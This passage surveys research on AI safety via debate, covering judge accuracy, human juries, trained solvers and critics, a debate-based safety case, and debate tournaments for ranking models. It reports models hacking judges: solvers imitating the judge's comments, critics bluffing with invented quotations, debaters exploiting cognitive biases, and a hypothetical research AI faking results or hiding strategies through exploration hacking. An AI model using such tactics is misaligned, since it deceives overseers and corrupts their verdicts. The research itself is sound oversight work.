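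On questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed.

| Judge | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to benefit from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro could gain little from arguments made by copies of itself. That leaves two judges that debate should have helped, and only one of them clearly improved. Even that improvement is weak evidence, because its p-value was 0.037 and four judges were tested.

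Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but half of the consultants were told to defend the wrong answer. The comparison is more informative when the strong model chooses its own answer. Judges were about as likely to believe a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as one that had chosen the right answer. With an opponent present, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. That is probably better for training, since approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

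Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge example debates, which made no clear difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. The researchers suspect that a weak judge then relies on its own reasoning over the better reasoning in the debate.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported clearer gains from debate with nothing hidden from the judge. In each of five pairings, a strong model proposed an answer, the same model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A program could check every answer. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own answer.

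The table gives error rates for the critic and for the judge under three conditions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge, answer only | Critic | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 21.7% | 10.7% | 19.5% | 12.1% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24.2% | 9.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | +14.0 points |
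| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37.0% | 21.9% | 30.3% | 19.3% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.7% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 16.9% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1% | 23.7% | 23.6% | 22.4% | −0.2 points |

The last two differences are indistinguishable from zero. The error rates cover each full run, while the macro-F1 figures cover only the problems that every format completed, so the two don't match exactly. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate.

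In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or about the same. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic has this advantage and the judge also checks what the critic says. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone isn't enough for debate to help.

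One programming problem shows how a good judge checks a critic's claim. The task was to build a tree with n points and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The proposed program rejected totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, added ticks to a table and approved the program. With a critic who pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through a three-point tree, found that its total could not be below 5, and saw that the program would accept lower totals.

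In a similar case, a critic correctly told the judge gpt-oss-20B that a program gave the wrong output when the input was 0. The judge wrote that the program had a special rule for 0, which it didn't, and approved it with 99% confidence. When this judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67 to 82% of the time. With a critic, it had done so only 16 to 31% of the time. Another model, Claude Opus, produced these rates by reading a sample of the transcripts, and no person checked its ratings, but the drop is too large to be sampling error.

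Five pairings can't establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. A measure that ranked the pairings at random would put the three successes on top one time in ten, and the researchers looked at several measures. The two conditions were also unmet in the same pairings, so the data can't show whether a good critic would help a judge who doesn't check. Both puzzle pairings succeeded, so only the code pairings allow a comparison between success and failure.

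In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after the debate was within three points of the critic's. The judge had, in effect, adopted the critic's verdict. That is useful if the critic is honest, but then the organisers could ask the critic directly, without a judge. The experiment doesn't test the harder case for supervision, a critic that tries to mislead the judge, because every critic argued for its own view.

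The critic helps less when the judge is better. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pairing with the larger Qwen model, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while after debate it stayed at about 0.84, so the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt as well, the gain fell to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not help either judge. One judge's score barely changed, and the other's fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

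### The rebuttals added nothing

All of the gain came from the critic's opening verdict. Judges who saw only that verdict did as well as judges who read the full debate, and the two groups agreed on 94 to 99% of verdicts. For the Claude pairing, the short version cost about $0.76 per puzzle and the full debate cost $1.55, so an organiser who only needs a verdict can stop after the first critique.

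According to the theory, rebuttals are important because they can expose a false objection or a false defence. An honest critic rarely makes false objections, so there was little for rebuttals to expose here. In one case, a critic misread a correct answer, and it repeated the mistake even after the rebuttal quoted the right line.

### When the answer key is wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had reported much worse results, in which debate lost to consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the judge approved 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution.

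Elasky and colleagues now attribute that figure to faults in the benchmark. They had several models review every task, and the models flagged 646 tasks as faulty. One task required a series of dates with as many entries as there were days in a range, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs correctly returned ten dates, and the judge approved. The benchmark's test required nine, so the approval counted as an error.

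Faulty tests can hurt debate more than consultancy, because a critic can truthfully say that a sensible solution will fail the test. This explanation is plausible, and Elasky and colleagues have corrected the tasks. But the gains in the May experiments came from different tasks, so they don't show that debate would have won in February with a better answer key. When both debaters and the judge agree on an answer that doesn't match the key, organisers should check the key.

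### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) covers 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts by models. The questions are about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Each participant chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers picked their samples so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the technology in general.

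In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it funded research on such flights and then gave up on them as unviable. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no outside experts check them, which risked mistakes. In this pair, the "false" statement is partly true, because the government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the programme in 1971.

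Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among the 92 people who read a debate and answered again. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The difference was clearer among people who changed their minds.

| Condition | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

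Debate corrected about a third of the people who started out wrong and misled about a tenth of those who started out right. Consultancy moved both groups about equally, as one would expect if people tended to follow a consultant who was wrong half the time. It also raised people's average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with other judges, and they improved less. Across all 324 readers, accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries, so debate did help these judges.

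Debate probably helped more than consultancy, but this experiment is too small to be sure. The reported p-values compare each group with its own starting point, and a clear gain in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ. In a rough comparison based on the counts, the 92 debate readers improved by 19 points more than the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 17. With all 324 readers, the difference falls to 13 points, with a margin of about 15.

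The researchers also tested whether a debate changes what people believe about the wider topic. Another 89 people read a debate on one aspect of a technology and answered a question about a different aspect. They scored 58.4%, nearly the same as people who were asked about the aspect they had read about. That result is also compatible with guessing, so it only weakly suggests that the effect carries over.

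After a debate, 74% of the judgments in which people reported at least 75% confidence were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments. An organiser could therefore accept the confident verdicts and have the rest reviewed.

### Juries

Letting several human judges vote is a simple way to get more accurate answers from them. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study.

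The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had judged alone. The result is about what we would expect if the judges were independent, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time is right about 63% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of groups that were right from 45 to 47, so there is no good evidence yet that it beats a plain majority.

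Discussion did not improve accuracy. When people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. An organiser with three judges should therefore collect their votes before letting them talk.

The accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 51% to 48% after a discussion, while that of panels of seven judges drawn from five different models rose from 58% to 64%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so either kind of variety could explain the gain. Forcing three copies of the same model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority often gave in to the majority whether or not it was right.

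### What model judges already know

When models judged these debates alone, only GPT-5.2's accuracy clearly improved, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and fell by about as much after consultancy. A direct test showed no difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no clear change.

The models started far ahead of the people, probably because the facts were in their training data. A debate gave the models little new information, but people learned facts from it. In that respect, the human result resembles the earlier experiments with hidden texts. Nobody withheld an article from these participants, but they lacked information that Claude Opus 4.5 had. The study can't show how people would do on a question where they have all the facts and only the reasoning is difficult.

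The researchers tried to simulate a mistaken person by prompting models to hold a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then got 4% of the specific questions right before a debate and 20% after. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% to 8%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong. A model that stuck to the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

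Small models had a more basic problem. Gemma-3-4B mostly chose whichever argument it read first, and its accuracy fell from 72% before the debates to 48% after them. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 27% when the same argument came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. Organisers can detect this bias by giving the judge every debate in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

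### Contested claims

In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, topics many people feel strongly about. On claims about COVID-19, people who read a debate were about ten points more accurate than people who heard from a single adviser. The advantage was largest, about 15 points, among people who already held mainstream views. Debate also moved sceptics towards the accurate answer, but only by about five points.

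That is the opposite of the pattern in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, where people who began with a false general belief gained 24 points and those with a true one gained 9. The difference may come from the topics. A person who doubts that supersonic airliners ever existed has probably never thought about it and can give up the idea easily, while a person who distrusts vaccines may have held that view for years. But neither group in the newer study showed a statistically clear gain on its own, so the contrast is at most suggestive.

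In both studies, people who started with the wrong view were still the least accurate at the end. In the newer one, their accuracy was 44%, worse than guessing. A supervisor's mistaken beliefs are therefore a weakness in the method, and an organiser should ask judges what they believe before the debate and report results separately for each initial belief.

### Tricks aimed at the judge

The debaters described so far argued as well as they could, but nobody told them to exploit the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave debaters that instruction in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

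In most of the debates, one side used one of four tricks: placing a favourable framing early (anchoring), arguing at greater length, using logical fallacies, or using technical jargon. Each trick appeared on the culprit's side in some debates and on the innocent suspect's side in others, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of the truth. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically clear by itself.

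An effect of this size could cancel most of the ten-point gain that people got from debates in the previous study. The design of Liu and colleagues' study suggests some caution, because they kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. The tricks in the study are therefore more effective than average. The longer arguments also contained an extra reason, and it can be reasonable to be persuaded by one.

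The most important limitation is that the opponent never got to respond to the trick, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches. In a real debate, the opponent could point out that an argument was padded or rested on a false choice. That might help, because people who correctly identified the side with the trick chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%). The experiment shows that people can be manipulated, but it doesn't test whether a good opponent can protect them.

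Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. This gap may come mostly from the stories rather than the speaking order. The honest side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the culprits may just have been easier to identify in the stories where it spoke first. Repeating the debates with the order reversed would show how much the order matters.

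Among readers who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that directs them to the evidence, as some researchers have proposed for courts. Nobody has yet tested whether a checklist would help here, and the readers who focused on physical evidence may simply have been more careful.

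### How far a protocol favours the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their agent score difference on 100 school mathematics problems. This measure compares a system's success in defending the truth with its success in defending a falsehood. The debaters were Claude and DeepSeek models, some with a calculator, and the judge was the small model GPT-4o-mini.

These results use a version of the measure based on squared errors instead of logarithms. It equals twice the gap between the probabilities the judge gives the system's answer in the two cases, so halving the published scores gives the gap in percentage points.

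| Protocol | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 68 to 71 points |
| No help | 62 points |
| One argument for one side | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 14 to 18 points |

Debate gives the judge only a small advantage over having no help. In the versions with simultaneous speeches, the judge's average confidence in the right answer rises from about 81% to about 85%. This result is preliminary because the test used 100 easy problems and one judge.

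Consultancy's very low score is more surprising. The judge favoured the truth about as well after reading a single argument as it did without help, but did much worse when it could question the consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. If so, debate's advantage over interactive consultancy in some experiments would have been smaller against a single written argument. Designers should include that comparison, which is also simpler and cheaper to run.

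### As the gap in ability grows

The judges in these experiments were at most a few years behind the debaters. Future systems may be much further ahead of their supervisors, so how judges' accuracy changes as debaters get stronger matters more than any single score. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, mainly on questions about a hidden article. That is mildly encouraging, but the two debaters were equally strong, and a supervisor may not have an honest debater as capable as the system it is checking.

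In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues treated supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system trying to get past it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven. They had models of different strengths play four games and fitted curves showing how skill at each game depends on general ability. Each curve is flat for models too weak to play the game at all, then rises, then flattens again when additional ability no longer helps.

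They used the curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If one big step works 50% of the time and each of two smaller steps works 75% of the time, the chain succeeds 56% of the time. If each smaller step works only 65% of the time, the chain succeeds 42% of the time, less often than the single step.

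Engels and colleagues estimated a success rate of 52% for debate when the supervised system is 400 points ahead of the original overseer, compared with 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10% for spotting a hidden back door in code, and 9% for a war game. Part of the difference comes from the rules, which make the overseer's job easier in some games than in others. In all four games, the success rate fell further as the supervised system grew stronger.

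## What happens when models are trained to win debates

The debaters in the previous section followed a prompt and argued in much the same way whether or not the judge believed them. The original proposal also called for training the system on the judge's verdicts, so those debates tested only half of it. Training makes winning arguments more likely, so over thousands of debates a model can learn whatever persuades the judge. Suppose a judge accepts wrong solutions slightly more often when they end with "I have checked this answer." A prompted model might write that sentence now and then, with little effect on the judge's accuracy. But if training rewards the sentence, even slightly, the model may end up writing it in every solution.

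Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Judge hacking is one form of it, and either side in a debate can do it.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues, reported an early, mildly encouraging result. Training debaters against copies of themselves raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points on reading-comprehension questions about texts the judge couldn't see. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain. But the experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time, so the study couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

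### A critic in the training loop

In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics. Each round of training has four steps.

1. A solver reads a problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. A critic reads the problem and the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. A judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers run the judge eight times and average the votes.
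4. Each side gets its share of the votes as its reward. If six of the eight favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The training then makes well-rewarded responses more likely.

One model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, plays both the solver and the critic. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which training never changes. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems correctly. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the solver for most of the training.

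Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a single-player baseline, in which the judge reads the solution without a critique. They also trained a solver on the answer key to see roughly how good it could get with perfect rewards. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure progress. After training, they kept only the solver's first answer, so the finished model responds to users without the extra computation of a debate.

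### How to see a judge getting worse

A solver's reward can rise just because the judge is getting easier to fool. To detect this, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the answer key:

MCC = (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Here a is the number of right answers the judge approves, b the number of wrong answers it approves, c the number of right answers it rejects, and d the number of wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right both early and late in training, but learns to make its wrong answers more convincing.

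| | Right answers approved (of 70) | Wrong answers approved (of 30) | Solver's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Late | 68 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

The reward has gone up by 0.2 although the solver is no better at mathematics. The problem shows up as a fall in MCC, which Kenton and colleagues use as their definition of reward hacking.

In the single-player baseline, the reward kept rising while MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver had learned to write comments as if it were the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

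With a critic, MCC held steady for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

### Two points of accuracy

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key improved on the judge alone by 4.7 points, and debate achieved 2.1 of those points, or about 45%.

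That percentage is very uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range from about a sixth to about three-quarters. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The answer-key figure also comes from a single training run, compared with three for the baseline and four for debate.

Debate's stability matters more than the two-point difference between the peaks. To get 72.6% from the baseline, a developer has to stop training near the peak, which Kenton and colleagues found by checking the answer key. Developers would use debate on tasks that have no key, such as open-ended research, where they would see only the reward, which keeps climbing after accuracy has started to fall. With debate, a developer who trains for too long loses little. Comparing the two peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it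 would be in practice.

Debate takes longer to reach its peak, because only half of each batch trains the solver and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. But the simpler alternatives they tried did worse than the baseline. The solver hacked the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

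The rewards also overrode the prompts. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, and one wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, these solvers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because agreeing with the solver brought no reward. A designer who wants an honest critic has to reward honesty, since the effect of asking for it in the prompt won't last.

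### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The solver then hacked the judge faster, with or without a critic. Adding a third turn, in which the solver answers the critique, raised solver accuracy with the weak judge to nearly the level reached with the standard judge and two turns. The extra turn did not help the standard judge.

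When the solver could not offer a rebuttal, the critic won by bluffing, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. A rebuttal from the solver gave the weak judge something to check the critic against. The judge then paid more attention to the mathematics, although the solver also started writing in capital letters and accusing the critic.

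There must be a limit to how weak the judge can be. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that prompted debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The weakened judge was still a fairly capable model with its reasoning turned off, so this experiment can't show where that level lies for training.

### What the word limit costs

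All of these results depend on limiting the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing the critic for going over. In the early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. One likely reason is that a solver that loses every debate gets the same reward for right and wrong solutions, so it has nothing to learn from.

The critic also has an advantage because it goes second. It can adapt its attack to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that hacks the judge unless designers restrict the players.

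If a subtle error takes more than the critic's 150-word limit to explain, the judge may approve the solution, and training will reinforce the error. The limit also didn't stop the critic from trying to manipulate the judge. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had really skipped, but also to quibble over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It wrote in bold and capitals, and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic flaw.

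Kenton and colleagues can tolerate some of this because they discard the critic after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. The comparison works only while the judge can still tell good objections from bad ones.

A further experiment suggests that the judge is part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could recognise errors, but the judge was either too inconsistent or too hard to sway for the critic to learn how to explain them.

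### The same idea with a worse critic

Earlier in 2026, Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, mostly with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver became more accurate, and with the small judge its accuracy ended up between that of the single-player baseline and that of a model trained on the answer key. But the judge got worse, because the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution was correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

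The solver improved even though the judge got worse, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that did better than average. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most of the right solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as the wrong ones, so the solver learns to produce them. The danger is that the critic keeps improving until both acceptance rates reach zero.

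Several differences could explain why the DeepMind judge held up better. The critic in the Wells experiment could write up to 768 tokens (pieces of words), or very roughly 550 words, and always spoke last. The Wells experiment also used a weaker judge. The DeepMind critic bluffed in much the same way once the researchers weakened their judge, which supports this last explanation.

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Qwen could already solve most of the set Wells and colleagues used, so they had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. If a solver gets 90% of its answers right, an honest critic can win only one debate in ten, and winning more often requires making things up. Nobody has varied all of these factors separately. Wells and colleagues also reported only one run of each version, so some of the difference may be chance.

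### Does the critic need training?

Training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested debate rules with best-of-N sampling instead, which means generating many responses and keeping the one that scores best. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 responses and cost around $500.

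Suppose the judge gives one solution a 90% chance of being correct and another 80%. After the strongest critique of each, these estimates fall to 30% and 70%. The method picks the first solution without a critic and the second with one. The researchers then check whether the chosen solutions are right.

On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, a form of judge hacking that requires no training. With a critic added, the same selection raised accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

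Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped much more when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over all of them. This suggests that a designer with spare resources would do better to collect several independent critiques before trying to make one critic more aggressive.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Both findings could be right. Best-of-N sampling picks from what a model already writes, one question at a time, so it can't find a trick that works on every question, such as imitating the judge. But over a long training run, a solver has time to learn how to beat a critic that never changes.

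The main analysis of the Arcadia results uses only 28 questions. The debaters also had no private reasoning, and without it a critic often listed several nonexistent flaws before finding a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline such an argument for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The system would work in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, send out a research paper, and then be reset.

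The argument consists of four claims: training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game, a system that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers, further training during use keeps the error rate low, and a few errors can't do serious harm.

For the last claim, suppose that sabotage takes at least ten bad actions, that the system takes 200 actions per run, and that 1% of them are bad on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in 25,000. But the same error rate allows about 200 bad actions over 100 runs, and a system that could choose when to make its errors across runs could put ten of them into one. Buhl and colleagues therefore need the runs to be isolated from one another.

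The DeepMind solver's error rate is far higher than this. It still got about a quarter of the validation problems wrong. Many of these were surely honest mistakes on hard problems, but they count too, because the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers and assumes that every error does as much harm as possible.

The experiments also bear on the first claim. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training and found that both had roughly stopped improving. This suggests the training had settled, but not necessarily on the best play. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For instance, a critic might never use a good argument, to keep people from learning about it. They call the lack of a reliable way to rule this out a major gap. Solvers that abandon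 an instruction to answer wrongly are only weak evidence about exploration hacking, because nothing suggests they were trying to resist the training.

The second claim depends on judges having no large systematic errors. Random errors average out over many debates, but training teaches models to exploit errors that always go the same way. The critic that succeeded with long critiques exploited such an error in a model judge, and Liu and colleagues tested tricks that exposed similar weaknesses in people. The sketch would use models that imitate human judges, so its judges could have both kinds of weakness. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate helped human judges more reliably than model judges, which adds to the concern.

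The second claim also needs a protocol that doesn't reward obfuscated arguments. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for this, while Kenton and colleagues used a single critique, which can't test it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game with rewards carefully matched to the theory, but found that the theory's assumptions didn't hold in practice.

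Buhl and colleagues say that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally, because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The plan to keep training the system during use partly answers this objection. However, these experiments all end before a system goes into use, so they don't test the third or fourth claim.

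## Ranking models by having them debate

The developers in the previous section needed a judge who could find the truth. Ranking models is easier because the judge only has to tell better debaters from worse ones, but it is less clear what the ranking measures.

### How a tournament runs

The organiser starts with a list of motions, the questions or statements the models will debate. Some have an official answer, like an exam question, while others are open, such as "Can alternative energy effectively replace fossil fuels?", one of 25 topics in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024). Two models take opposite sides and speak in turn, and each can read all earlier speeches. A judge or panel then reads the transcript and names a winner or, in some formats, calls a draw. The models swap sides and debate the same motion again.

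Swapping sides matters because few motions are equally easy to argue from both sides. Suppose model A beats model B in 62% of debates on balanced motions. On a motion where one side would win 80% of debates between equal models, the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning wins into ratings, gives A an 87% chance of winning with the easy side and a 29% chance with the hard one. Without a swap, the assigned side would affect the result more than skill. With a swap, A wins 58% of debates on average, compared with 62% on balanced motions. If a model has to win both debates to win the motion, 65% of these lopsided motions end in a draw, compared with 47% of balanced ones. An organiser therefore learns more per debate from balanced motions.

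If every model debates every other, the number of debates grows quickly as models are added. Eleven models make 55 pairs, and if each pair debates 50 motions twice, swapping sides the second time, that makes 5,500 debates. With 35 models, the same plan would take 59,500. Large tournaments therefore run only some of the debates and estimate the ranking from those.

When debate questions have official answers, organisers can check how often the judge sided with the correct one. On an open motion, they can only compare the judge's verdict with those of other judges. But open motions cover the policy and value questions that people actually debate, and they have no answer key that could leak into a model's training data.

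### Arguing over exam questions

Cao and Zhao took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and removed the wrong options. One model defended the official answer. The other was told that this answer was wrong, and had to propose an alternative and argue for it. After two rounds, the judge, GPT-4o, could name a winner or ask for another round, with a maximum of five rounds. If the judge still hadn't named a winner, the defender won.

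Each of the eleven models took part in 1,000 debates.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Debates won (of 1,000) | Exam rank | Debate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 | 6 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 385 | 7 | 8 |
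| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48% | 263 | 9 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 395 | 10 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 | 11 | 11 |

The two rankings are close, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Much of that agreement comes from the models' wide range of ability, since almost any test would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet above Mistral 7B. Among the top six models, the correlation is only 0.66.

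Cao and Zhao think debate measures reasoning skills that the exam misses, and give Claude 3.5 Haiku's rise of two places as an example. That may be true, but the exam ranking is too imprecise to show it. On 50 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and Haiku was only six questions behind GPT-4o. Some of the models that moved may have changed rank because of luck on the exam.

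The debate results were at least consistent. If A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C, with one marginal exception across the 55 pairs. A second tournament, with five open models and 448 graduate-level science questions, had no exceptions. A new model can therefore be ranked without debating every other model. It first debates a model from the middle of the ranking, then one ranked higher or lower depending on the result, so four opponents are enough to place it among eleven.

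Consistency doesn't show what the debates measure, though. DeepSeek V3 won 78% of its debates against Llama 3.1 8B when it argued against the official answer, and 88% when it defended it. Over both roles, DeepSeek won 83% of the debates, while the judge sided with the official answer only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

Mistral 7B did even worse, winning 10% of its debates against DeepSeek when it had the official answer. Cao and Zhao take this to show how well the format detects real competence. But it also means that in nine out of ten of these debates, the judge preferred an answer that the exam counts as wrong. Exam keys do contain mistakes, but surely not that many, so DeepSeek's greater strength included the ability to win with a wrong answer.

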